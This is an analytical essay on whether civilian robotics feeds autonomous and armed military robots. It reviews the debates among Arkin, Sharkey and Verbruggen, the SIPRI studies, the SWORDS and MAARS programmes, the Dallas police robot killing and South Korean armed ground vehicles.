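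Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Fear and anger would not cloud its judgement. It could combine information from more sensors faster than a person, and it could report abuses by the soldiers beside it. It also need not ignore facts that don't fit its expectations, a human failing that he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

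Arkin's laboratory designed software called an ethical governor to hold an armed robot to the law. It checks each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the attack only if the attack breaks none of them and a human commander has obligated the robot to carry it out. In the UNODA chapter, Arkin describes how researchers later used the same approach in a small humanoid robot that intervenes when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start to go wrong, which shows how general robot software can be. Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that the weapon version was a prototype that had run only in simulation. In 2017 he thought such software was probably a decade or two from the battlefield.

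Sharkey objects that the governor depends entirely on other systems to identify what is in front of the robot. If the vision software mistakes a farmer for a gunman, the governor can approve an attack that would be lawful against a gunman but kills the farmer. Sharkey's doubts about sensors date from 2012, and computers have become far better at interpreting images since then. His legal objections are less dated. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little guidance. On proportionality, software can already help choose a weapon that kills fewer bystanders, but Sharkey thinks a responsible commander has to decide the harder question of whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all.

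In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow is more sympathetic to Arkin than most critics are. He accepts that the targeting problem gets much easier when armies confine autonomous weapons to narrow settings. Pratt's example was the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires only at incoming objects too small and fast to have a person inside. But Sparrow points out that Arkin's test, whether the robot does better than a human would, judges actions essentially by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person won't change their mind because of a lower death toll. Sparrow thinks the basis for that belief is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed but strong enough to support a ban.

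Arkin's best argument, that a robot has no need to shoot first, also applies to a remotely driven robot, because its operator is somewhere safe. Pratt thought that for years to come a human would be best at deciding whether to fire, except where the decision had to be made faster than any human could make it. The survey of soldiers in Iraq shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that a robot would do better.

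Autonomous weapons do not fit easily with the view that robots are tools. Pratt told Michigan Public (2015) that a DRC robot was really "a puppet", and whoever controls a puppet should answer for what it does. When a weapon selects its own target, Sharkey argues, the fault might lie with the commander who sent it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it. Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, but his list of people to hold accountable includes scientists and industrialists as well as commanders and soldiers, so responsibility no longer falls only on the user.

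### What happens after the sale

Rules on how robots are used work only if someone can identify the users and enforce the rules. A manufacturer knows its first customer, but that customer may resell the robot, give it away or lose it in a retreat. When a laboratory publishes software for free, there is no customer to identify. Pratt told Defense One that he worried more about a nation that cared less than the United States about errors. That worry is reasonable, but the rules he prefers work less well on such nations.

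Arkin replies that a ban would work even less well. He notes that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139 without much lasting effect on standoff weapons. He thinks existing law covers autonomous weapons, because it forbids anyone to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards, and said he was not averse to a ban. If poor enforcement counts against a ban, though, it also counts against rules on use. Arkin could fairly answer that unlawful attacks are easier to detect than forbidden software, because attacks leave bodies and witnesses, while a developer can keep the software on a laptop.

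There are options besides controlling users and stopping research. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) proposes norms that would let roboticists keep publishing openly while reducing the risk of misuse. Some manufacturers have pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, so they evidently think they bear part of the responsibility.

The view also assumes that having robots does not change what armies choose to do with them. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, describes military robots as the latest in a long line of weapons, from stones to bombers, that put fighters further from their enemies and made killing easier. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. Robots that take over the danger save those soldiers' lives, but by reducing the expected deaths they may also make the next war easier to start.

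Among the objections to his own work, Arkin lists the concern that robots could make it easier to start wars, and he says that some of the objections are not unique to robots. That is true, since cruise missiles also let a government attack without risking many of its own people. But if earlier weapons also made war easier, then the equipment armies have does affect what they do. Arkin also cites the historian Joanna Bourke on a "technological imperative" to make full use of new equipment.

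Pratt answered that countries can decline to use a weapon, as they did with biological weapons. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. A 1925 treaty had banned only their use in war, and governments decided this was not enough.

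## The view that civilian technology moves to weapons slowly

Mark Gubrud and Gill Pratt disagreed about the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but both assumed that armies could use the technology it produced. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks people make this assumption too easily. In a 2019 article for the journal Global Policy, she examined the common claim that civilian innovation contributes to the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners use the claim to argue that a ban is urgent, and opponents use it to argue that a ban would be impractical. She argued that little was known about how the transfer happens in practice, and that armies find it harder to obtain and use civilian technology than people tend to think.

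In a speech that December, she said the obstacles to transfer were not fundamental and predicted that it would increase slowly as the two industries got to know each other. Beyond the Horizon, a Brussels think tank, put the speech online.

### What gets in the way

Verbruggen argues that a weapon depends on much more than its own parts. Soldiers have to train with it, mechanics have to maintain it, and it has to fit the vehicles, habits and contracts an army already has. Civilian software depends on quite different arrangements, so a product that works well in one setting may be of little use in the other. An army can adopt a principle from basic research fairly easily, but the closer a technology is to a finished product, the more its civilian and military versions differ.

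The defence and software industries also work differently. A government tells a defence company what it wants, waits years for it, and then keeps the result for a long time with few changes. It cares more about quality than price, and the researchers traditionally don't own what they invent. Software companies work in more or less the opposite way, sharing code and datasets, giving engineers a lot of freedom to experiment, and trying to please a mass market. Many of them don't think government contracts are worth the paperwork, according to a summary of the article by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project.

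Few people know both the technology industry and the military. Technology companies employ few veterans, so their engineers often don't know what soldiers need, and the two sides don't trust each other much. Cooperation is relatively easy in Israel, which has conscription and where about 90 percent of technology workers are veterans. The situation also differs in China, where the public and private sectors are not clearly separated. Verbruggen warns that most research on the subject covers only the United States.

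Some engineers refuse to do military work. Google's managers were willing to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, but many of their staff were not. Verbruggen pointed out that the protests of spring 2018 coincided with anger at President Trump's immigration policies, and that many of them were against working for the immigration enforcement agency. Technology companies also employ people from many countries, who may feel no patriotic duty to help the Pentagon. Other engineers worry that someone will later turn a harmless product into a weapon.

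An army that overcomes these obstacles still has to adapt the product. Verbruggen wrote that nobody can take a finished program, rename some variables "and add a machine gun to it." Machine-learning software needs examples to train on, and war is too unpredictable to provide them easily. Armies have plenty of data, but often haven't labelled it and can't easily share it with contractors who lack security clearances. Military technical standards also differ from civilian ones. Some applications, such as swarms and wargames, interest hardly anyone except armies, so someone has to develop them specially.

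Some of these barriers come from politics and habit, and could disappear within a few years. Protests that were partly about one president's policies are a weak basis for a long-term prediction. Making a robot work against an enemy who is trying to fool it is a much more lasting problem.

### What the Stockholm institute found

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and armaments, had already investigated where autonomy in weapons comes from. Its two mapping studies give figures on this, but they aren't independent support for Verbruggen because she worked on both.

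*Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) divides the work of universities, government agencies and companies into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Civilian and military work often look the same until the development stage, when engineers start to meet the requirements of a particular user. Soldiers want equipment that performs well and survives, while civilian buyers may care more about price or ease of use. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lets its researchers take military money only for basic and applied research.

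Boulanin sorted the military projects he could find into five categories. Some dealt with general problems in AI, such as getting a learning system to explain its decisions. Others aimed to interpret battlefield images, to help people and machines communicate, to let a few people control many cooperating vehicles, or to make individual uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. No project openly aimed at a weapon that could carry out an offensive mission with no human involved, but several could provide parts of one. The closest was probably DARPA's CODE, in which a group of drones would find and attack targets while one supervisor approved or rejected their plans.

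Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compiled a dataset of 381 military systems, 175 of them armed. They looked for autonomy in movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation between systems, and the monitoring of a system's own condition. Movement was by far the most common, with 277 systems able to direct their own motion in some way, although most of those that could navigate only followed coordinates an operator had entered. At least 154 systems used autonomy in targeting. In 50 of these, the software advised a person, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. The rest were unarmed, or it was unclear whether they could fire on their own.

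Most of the 49 weapons protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, under human supervision, because a person would react too slowly. The only offensive type was the loitering weapon, which waits over an area until it finds a type of target that people chose in advance. Target recognition software had worked on the same principle since the 1970s, comparing what the sensors detected with a library of stored signatures. Civilian robotics contributed little to this. Arms companies built such weapons because armies wanted missile defences and smart munitions, and halting work on rescue robots would not have stopped them. The study is good evidence about the past, but it also found that machine learning, where civilian companies were strongest, was barely used in weapons outside the laboratory.

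### Who pays

Civilian companies led the newer work on autonomy. Smartphones made chips, batteries and sensors cheaper, and Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor for its games console, gave robot builders a cheap 3D scanner. Five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. A defence company has essentially one customer, so it rarely develops a product until the government has promised to buy it. This has affected the contractors' patents. Howell, Rathje and colleagues calculated that the major contractors produced 15 percent more innovations than similar firms outside defence in 1976, but at least 15 percent fewer by 2019. They measured innovations by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

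Governments still pay for much of the military work. The US Defense Department spent $149 million on autonomy research in 2015, nearly half of it on cooperation between people and machines. DARPA received 29 percent and the Office of Naval Research 25 percent. The department also earmarked $18 billion for autonomy over the next five years, which must cover far more than laboratory research. No other major arms producer published a comparable figure, so the studies show who funds the work much more clearly for the United States than for Russia, China or Israel.

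Civilian robotics is ahead partly because its problems are easier. The makers of a hotel robot can map the hotel in advance, and nobody is trying to defeat the robot. A military robot has to cope with unfamiliar ground and an enemy who may jam or deceive it. For this reason, SIPRI expected arms companies to stay important as the ones who adapt what civilian companies invent.

Procurement slows the transfer further. Most defence ministries organise their purchases around vehicles and aircraft, which take decades to develop, so the software can be out of date by the time the machine enters service. Often one contractor also controls the standards, which makes it hard to add anyone else's software. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought these problems would slow autonomy but not stop it. They made a large exception for small robots, which almost anyone, including terrorists, can buy, adapt and arm.

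### A claim about friction

Pratt's view that dual use doesn't matter is partly ethical, since it makes the user responsible for the harm. Verbruggen's claim is about how much work it takes to turn civilian technology into a weapon. Someone could accept her claim and still think it wrong to do that work, or reject it and still blame only the user. New evidence could also prove her wrong, but it could hardly refute the belief that a machine should never decide to kill.

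If turning civilian software into a weapon requires someone to collect military data, rewrite the software and test it against an enemy's tricks, regulators can enforce a ban by looking for that work instead of policing every robotics laboratory. Boulanin advised diplomats to concentrate on the development stage, because controls on basic research would be hard to enforce and might harm civilian innovation. Verbruggen, quoted in Intimacies of Remote Warfare, concluded that "effective governance is thus within reach."

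Her argument fits the DARPA Robotics Challenge less well than it fits Google. DARPA chose the tasks, paid many of the teams and required a licence to their technology, so the programme started with the contracts and military contacts that commercial companies lack. Its robots also had to work over a failing radio link, a problem that makers of hotel robots can mostly ignore. Refusals still mattered, as when SCHAFT turned down DARPA's money, but a military agency that sets up a rescue programme removes several of the barriers to transfer at the start.

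### Expertise against control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025), Johansen and Kruck, political scientists in Munich, offer a reason the friction might persist. A government that wants the best technology has to rely on private experts, who do their best work when left alone. But experts left alone may not build what the government wants, or may sell it to a rival. Strict control reduces these risks but also makes the experts less useful. They argue that no government can get the most of both competence and control, so it keeps changing its approach.

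They expect rapid technological change to push a government towards giving experts freedom, and strong rivalry with other powers to push it towards control. They traced American policy on autonomous weapons through four periods:

| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | American approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Build up expertise jointly with companies and universities |
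| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Leave companies mostly free, with voluntary guidelines |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Build up expertise inside the Defense Department |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Rely heavily on companies but bind them with strict rules |

Neither approach delivered what the military had planned. In the 2000s the Army relied on Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army struggled to oversee the company and eventually cancelled the programme. In the 2010s the Navy planned a combat drone that could fly from aircraft carriers, kept changing its requirements, and ended up with a drone that refuels other aircraft. In both cases the contractors were willing, which supports Verbruggen's view that refusal is only one of the obstacles, although the Navy also cited a tight budget.

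The theory itself is harder to judge. It has four combinations and four periods in one country, so if a single period were reclassified, the theory would no longer fit. The late 2010s are the doubtful case. Johansen and Kruck call technological change moderate in those years because AI patents levelled off and computing power grew at its usual rate, yet Boulanin and Verbruggen report that South Korea sped up its AI investment in 2016 because of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The more modest point, that governments create some of the friction themselves, is well supported. In the early 2020s the United States spent more on AI contractors while banning exports of AI chips to China. It has also slowed transfer from the military to civilians, by deliberately making GPS less accurate for civilian users until 2000 (The Next Web, 2025).

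### The barriers in 2026

Changes in funding and politics, especially in Europe, weigh against Verbruggen's prediction of a slow transition. Defence is becoming an explicit investment priority for the European Union, according to 28DIGITAL, a European innovation organisation. HEC Paris' *What future spillovers will defence tech create* warns technology founders against designing everything around "today's procurement wave", because they may be left with a warehouse of specialised prototypes when tensions ease. The warning suggests that start-ups are no longer avoiding defence.

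Universities are changing too. The EU's large research programmes used to fund only civilian or dual-use work, but in 2017 the EU began to fund defence research directly, with €90 million for the first three years. *How the hype around AI helps to legitimise the militarisation*, by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel, describes this change, which the group sees as part of the militarisation of European universities. The new funding doesn't show how many researchers have changed their minds about weapons.

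Verbruggen's barriers now stand roughly as follows:

| Barrier | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distance from technology companies | Lower in the United States. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with commercial companies, gained a larger budget and the power to sign flexible contracts. |
| Few personal ties, little trust | Lower, as more founders seek defence customers. |
| Secret or unlabelled data | Largely intact. Rivalry with China gives governments more reason to guard their data. |
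| Different technical standards | Lower for small American drones, because the Defense Innovation Unit keeps a list of vetted models and parts. Higher for Chinese ones, which US law bars government agencies from buying. |
| Slow procurement | Somewhat lower for small purchases. Large programmes have a long record of resisting reform. |
| Engineers who refuse | Weaker. They can still keep one company or laboratory out of weapons work, but armies have more alternatives. |
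| Needs that only armies have | Intact, though some start-ups now work on them from the outset. |

Start-ups that design for armies from the beginning avoid several of the barriers, because they don't have to convert a civilian product, win over reluctant staff or learn late what soldiers want. They can still use civilian parts and hire people who trained on civilian robots, so capability transfers even when no finished product does. In some countries the civilian and defence sectors were never as separate as Verbruggen's account suggests. Sezal and Giumelli (2022), in *Technology transfer and defence sector dynamics*, found that the usual distinction between them explained little about Dutch industry, where defence companies build their systems around civilian information technology.

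Her argument is strongest for the weapons she wrote about, which choose their own targets. A remotely driven weapon avoids much of the difficulty, because the operator can recognise a decoy or a civilian and the robot needs little military training data. Soldiers in Ukraine already use cheap wheeled robots in this way. The remaining obstacles are mostly fitting the payload, keeping the radio link open and finding enough robots to buy.

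## Does the hardware transfer? Bomb disposal robots fitted with weapons

The US Army found it easier to fit a machine gun to a remotely driven robot than to use the armed robot in combat. Its engineers took about six months to convert the TALON, a tracked bomb disposal robot made by the Massachusetts engineering company Foster-Miller, into an armed version called SWORDS. Three of these robots reached Iraq in 2007, but none ever fired in combat.

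The TALON had also done rescue work. According to a 2008 essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, one worked at the World Trade Center site for 45 days without maintenance, although it was too big for the most precarious areas. But the TALON had been in military service since 2000, and Army bomb squads relied on it in Iraq and Afghanistan. SWORDS shows how easily a life-saving robot can be armed, but the Army already used the robot and did not have to take it from civilians.

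### Why and how the Army armed the TALON

The Army said it armed the robots to protect its own soldiers. Michael Zecca, the SWORDS programme officer, said the goal was to "find, fix and finish the enemy" while exposing fewer troops to gunfire, as Magnuson reported in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*. American soldiers were fighting mostly in cities, where a robot could go round a corner or into a building before them. Gunshots were the second most common cause of casualties, after improvised bombs.

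In the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, Foster-Miller's Bob Quinn attributed the idea of arming the company's bomb disposal robot to soldiers who liked it but said "let's put some weapons on it". Quinn was selling the robot, so he had reason to stress the demand. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007), a less reliable source, reports that the company needed several years to persuade the Defense Department to try the armed robot, SWORDS, in Iraq. Both accounts may be true, since soldiers in the field can want something that officials at home do not.

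In 2004 the Army issued an operational needs statement, which let it buy equipment faster than usual. Foster-Miller and the Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey then fitted a TALON with a standard light machine gun on a remote-controlled mount, all of which were existing products. The cameras and night vision equipment came from the Army's own stock. Anthony Sebasto, a technology manager at Picatinny, told the Los Angeles Times that "not everything has to be super high tech". The mount could also take a rifle, a heavier machine gun, rockets or a grenade launcher, according to Gilmore (2006), in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*.

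The engineers changed the payload but kept most of the rest of the robot, including its tracks, motors and batteries. A soldier still drove it from a case with joysticks and a video screen, so someone who could operate a TALON already knew most of what they needed to operate SWORDS.

The Army spent about $2 million developing SWORDS. The Los Angeles Times gave the price of each armed robot as $200,000, and Strange Horizons gave it as $230,000. Quinn put an ordinary TALON at about $100,000 in Electronic Design's *Battle Droids Roll Into Harm's Way*, so arming one roughly doubled its price. StrategyPage attributed part of the increase to extra safety systems and expected the price to halve if Foster-Miller built more than 100. Developing SWORDS cost less than buying ten armed robots at $230,000 each, and DARPA later spent nearly fifty times as much as the development cost on the Robotics Challenge.

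The Los Angeles Times thought the TALON would give the Army an armed robot sooner than it would otherwise have had one, and expected SWORDS to reach combat years before the larger robots of Future Combat Systems, which the Army later cancelled. Foster-Miller's next armed robot gives a rough idea of the time saved. The company's engineers designed it from scratch, with help from the government, in around 18 months, which suggests that starting from a bomb disposal robot saved about a year.

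The SWORDS operator watched video from the robot's cameras, identified a target and pressed a button to fire, so SWORDS was not an autonomous weapon system.

### Why SWORDS never fired

In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of the robots to Iraq that spring, but it did not, and a year later it was still testing them. The safety tests took two years, about four times as long as the conversion, and Zecca admitted that they had "been a struggle". Their main aim was to make sure the gun fired only when the operator intended.

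The radio link caused some of the trouble. According to Strange Horizons, the programme's leaders told the journalist Noah Schachtman that earlier versions of the robot had sometimes failed to carry out an order, or had carried it out as much as eight seconds late. The engineers changed SWORDS so that it would act only on orders that arrived right away, and added a switch that shut the whole machine down.

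Three armed robots finally went to Iraq in June 2007 with the 3rd Infantry Division. By then the Army and Marines had more than 5,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, almost all of them unarmed. Early on, StrategyPage reported that tests had succeeded and that a brigade commander had asked for twenty more. But Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable sending the robots on combat missions, and that soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Quinn asked why, in that case, the Army did not "just put it on a tripod".

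The best-known explanation comes from Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes. In April 2008 he told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the gun turret had moved without a command. He said it had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) exaggerated this, reporting that the robots had swivelled round in Iraq and apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. The remark it quoted from Fahey was only that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move".

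Foster-Miller called the story an "urban legend". According to Strange Horizons, the company denied that SWORDS had moved unexpectedly in Iraq or elsewhere during that period, but admitted to three minor faults in earlier testing in the United States. It traced them to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating.

Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the incident happened at a demonstration for Army leaders shortly before the robots left. In this later account, the chassis moved, not the turret. The robots went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust", and the commander there had them weighed down with sandbags.

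These accounts differ about which part moved but are otherwise fairly consistent. The manufacturer admitted that earlier robots had moved when they shouldn't have, and officers stopped trusting SWORDS before it reached Iraq. Nobody has produced evidence that a SWORDS robot threatened American soldiers there.

Officials also blamed a lack of money. In *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), an Army spokesman said that limited funding was holding up 80 more robots that the Army had already approved. This contradicts Foster-Miller's later claim that the military had never planned to buy more than three. At $200,000 each, the 80 robots would have cost $16 million, compared with the $127 billion planned for Future Combat Systems. The Army could have found the money if its leaders had wanted the robots, but by 2008 its acquisition office had not asked for it.

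The Army never gave a full public explanation. The closest it came was a statement from its robotics project office to Popular Mechanics, quoted in *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), that some technical issues remained, SWORDS had no funding, and soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty. An article in Strange Horizons suggests that the technical issue may have been radio interference, because American convoys in Iraq jammed radio signals to stop insurgents setting off roadside bombs. This is a plausible guess. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security tested fourteen robots that search-and-rescue teams might use, including a TALON, and found that interference had "serious-to-catastrophic" effects on ten of them.

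Fahey attributed officers' reluctance to use SWORDS to the haste with which it was developed. The Army had built the robot under an urgent request and skipped the thorough engineering it would normally require, which made it quick and cheap to build. Fahey feared that one bad accident might keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

The Army also had too few armed ground robots to train with, so it could not develop tactics for using them. Quinn described this as a "chicken or the egg" situation. Robin Murphy described a similar problem with rescue robots.

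Some officers doubted that better tactics would have helped. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel writing at the Naval War College, thought stopping the test was wise whatever the reason. Shay believed armed ground robots would make violations of the law of war more likely, work against the principles of counterinsurgency and conflict with the ethics of the military profession. Shay also questioned how much safer they would make anyone. A Predator drone's pilot can sit in Nevada, but concrete and steel weaken a ground robot's radio signal so much that its operator in a city has to stay within a few dozen yards. Each robot also needs its own operator, so using robots does not reduce the number of soldiers an army needs.

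### MAARS: an arm or a gun on one chassis

Foster-Miller unveiled the successor to SWORDS, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), in October 2007, when SWORDS had been in Iraq for only about four months. Charles Dean, who managed the company's advanced robotics work, said in *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, that engineers had designed MAARS for combat from the beginning. The gun on SWORDS made the robot top-heavy, so it could tip over on rough ground, and the gun could not turn more than 20 degrees from straight ahead. MAARS was wider, longer and lower, and its turret turned in a full circle. At 350 pounds, it weighed almost three times as much as a TALON. Dean said that MAARS would not exist without SWORDS, so the Army and the company did learn something from the three SWORDS robots placed behind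 sandbags.

MAARS also had a mechanical arm that could replace the gun turret. QinetiQ North America's *Robot features interchangeable weapon and manipulator arm*, a press release from Foster-Miller's parent company, describes the swap as quick and says it turns a weapons platform into a bomb disposal tool. With the arm fitted, the robot could drag a wounded soldier, according to AFCEA. The company expected a common chassis and control unit to lower the price.

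SWORDS began as a bomb disposal robot, and engineers had to spend six months arming it. The buyer of a MAARS chassis got a bomb disposal robot and an armed robot in one purchase, so an observer would learn little about the buyer's intentions from the order for the chassis.

Bomb disposal money helped pay for the MAARS robot. According to SpaceWar's *QinetiQ North America Ships First MAARS Robot* (2008), Foster-Miller delivered the first one under a contract from the Explosive Ordnance Disposal/Low-Intensity Conflict Program, which belongs to a US counter-terrorism office. The programme's name covers fighting as well as bomb disposal, so nobody had diverted funds, but the contract does show that the same officials dealt with both.

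William Ribich, the head of QinetiQ North America's technology group, said that the remaining challenge was training soldiers and wasn't "technological in nature". He was probably half right, but Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on soldiers' equipment requirements at Fort Benning, raised problems that training alone might not solve. Every soldier in a nine-person squad has to be able to fire, but the one who controls the robot cannot use a weapon at the same time. The robot may also need covering fire, and if it breaks down, the squad can't leave the robot's machine gun for the enemy. England feared that armed robots might endanger more lives than they saved, because soldiers would have to protect them.

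In exercises at Fort Benning in 2008, soldiers playing the enemy sent teams to destroy the MAARS robots. Dean, who worked for the manufacturer, reported that the robots' operators beat those teams every time. England cautioned that the exercises were not a rigorous assessment. A rigorous one would have compared how well a unit did with and without the robot.

In a mock hostage rescue at Fort Polk, Louisiana, that August, a company demonstration used a TALON to blow open a steel-reinforced door. A MAARS then went in to help free the hostage and fired on the pretend captors. *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions* (Dubiel, 2008) quotes a battalion commander who thought a $300,000 robot was worth the price if it saved one soldier's life.

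MAARS did not get much further than demonstrations. Stars and Stripes' *Smart gun on wheels, robotic mule latest steps in automated warriors* (2012) reported that the Marines tested it with about 40 voice commands for moving and for turning its turret, while the operator kept control of firing. They were still trying it out at Camp Pendleton in July 2016, according to a photo caption in the Navy's All Hands (2016). Around that time, Magnuson found that American forces had no armed ground robots in their inventory. Armed robots had stayed out of service for almost ten years, even though there had been no disaster of the kind Fahey feared.

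Maaike Verbruggen had warned that adding a machine gun is not enough. Foster-Miller added one to a bomb disposal robot quickly and cheaply, but the Army then spent years making the robot safe to control. It never settled how a squad should fight alongside one or persuaded its own commanders to trust it. This case is consistent with her argument, although she was writing about autonomous weapons. A ban on fitting weapons to bomb disposal robots would therefore have stopped only the easiest step.

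### The Dallas police improvise

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for a plan that would not put anyone else in the line of fire. They came up with one in "about 15, 20 minutes", Brown said in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). They attached an explosive to the arm of the department's bomb disposal robot, drove the robot to the other side of a wall from the gunman and set off the explosive, killing him. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never before used a robot to kill someone.

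No company or laboratory developed anything for this use. The police department used a Remotec Andros that it had bought in 2008 for $151,000, and the robot suffered only minor damage to its arm. Remotec sold mounts for drills, X-ray machines and a shotgun, among other tools, so its customers already expected to change what the robot carried. The police also had people who knew how to drive it.

This counts as capability transfer, because a robot bought for another purpose let the police do something that night that they otherwise could not have done. It also took much less time than SWORDS, mainly because of the decisions involved rather than the engineering. Brown made one decision about one man and took responsibility for it, while the Army had to decide whether more than 80 robots would be safe around its own soldiers, month after month. Brown said it "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him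 and that he would do it again. Civil liberties advocates worried about the precedent, according to DW.

Soldiers had improvised in the same way. The Intercept's *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot* (2016) reports that armies almost never used surveillance and safety robots for lethal attacks, and that the few known cases were also improvised. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* reports that Peter Singer recalled one case in which soldiers used a surveillance robot to kill an insurgent. In August 2007, StrategyPage reported that troops had used unarmed robots to carry explosives to targets under enemy fire. If that is accurate, soldiers were attacking with ordinary bomb disposal robots while the Army kept its purpose-built armed ones behind sandbags.

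Shay's definition of an armed robot covers only robots with a part designed to kill, such as a rifle or grenade launcher. Shay deliberately left out bomb disposal robots, although their tools can injure or kill, so the Dallas robot would not have counted as armed. The definition is sensible for deciding what an army should buy, but it misses robots that are temporarily used as weapons.

### Firefighting robots and armed vehicles in South Korea

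Manufacturers now advertise the shared chassis as an advantage. In February 2026 Hyundai Motor Group (2026) announced that it was donating uncrewed firefighting robots to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Each has a water cannon, a system that sprays the robot itself, and a camera that helps the operator see better. The robots are built on the HR-Sherpa, an electric vehicle from the group's defence and rail company, Hyundai Rotem. The group describes it as a dual-use vehicle for civilians and the military. In 2025 Hyundai Rotem made it the centrepiece of its display of uncrewed systems for amphibious operations, as Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Rotem Makes Debut, Deploys Sherpa Forward* (2025) reported.

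The military vehicle came first, and the fire service gained a robot from it. There is no sign that the army gained anything from the firefighters. Having a civilian version did not win Hyundai the army's order either. In July 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency chose a rival vehicle, Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, in a programme worth 49.6 billion won.

A cargo drone from another Korean company, LIG D&A, is closer to what critics of rescue robots fear. Choi Ran (2026), in an article on uncrewed weapons for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the company originally developed the KCD-40 to take supplies to remote places and disaster areas that vehicles struggle to reach. The drone can carry more than 40 kilograms for over an hour, and it can attack if the customer replaces the supply box with a rifle or a missile. LIG D&A also sells a four-legged robot that can carry a camera,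 a radio jammer or a rifle, although its recommended load on rough ground is only about 10 kilograms. The article describes what the products could do and doesn't show that anyone has armed the cargo drone.

The Arion-SMET is an example of an armed vehicle ordered through an army's normal procurement system. It can carry about 450 kilograms, and the South Korean army and marines want it for moving supplies and casualties, surveillance and fire support. According to Choi's report from a Seoul trade fair, the version they are buying has a remotely controlled machine gun. Park Byung-ho, the Hanwha manager in charge, expected later versions to detect mines, launch guided missiles or defend against drones. Hanwha also makes small robots for finding and removing explosives.

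Parts of the Arion-SMET's design address problems that SWORDS had. If the radio signal weakens, the robot warns its operator, and if the link fails, it drives itself back the way it came. This autonomy covers only movement, and a person still fires the gun. But Park said that finding a target, tracking it, assessing it and prompting the operator to fire used to take about 30 seconds and now takes about five. SWORDS operators had to find the target on a video screen, whereas software can do much of that work on the Arion-SMET, and the operator may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake.

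Hanwha signed the production contract on 4 September 2026, according to *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026). Deliveries to infantry units will begin in 2027, twenty years after the first SWORDS robots arrived in Iraq.

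## Does the software transfer? Simulators, walking controllers and navigation

The four-legged robots that won DARPA's Subterranean Challenge (SubT) in 2021, a competition in searching tunnels, underground structures and caves, retraced their path until they regained radio contact if they had left radio range without permission. South Korea's armed Arion-SMET also turns back when it loses its radio link. There is no sign that Hanwha, its maker, took the idea from a rescue contest, and engineers with the same problem often reach the same solution. But copying software costs almost nothing, so an engineer who wants another team's solution can often download it.

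### What each layer of software does

Engineers usually split a mobile robot's software into modules that run at different speeds. In a walking robot, the motor controllers run about 200 to 1,000 times a second, the program that keeps it upright runs 50 to 200 times, and the programs that interpret the scene and plan a route run fewer than 30 times, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026).

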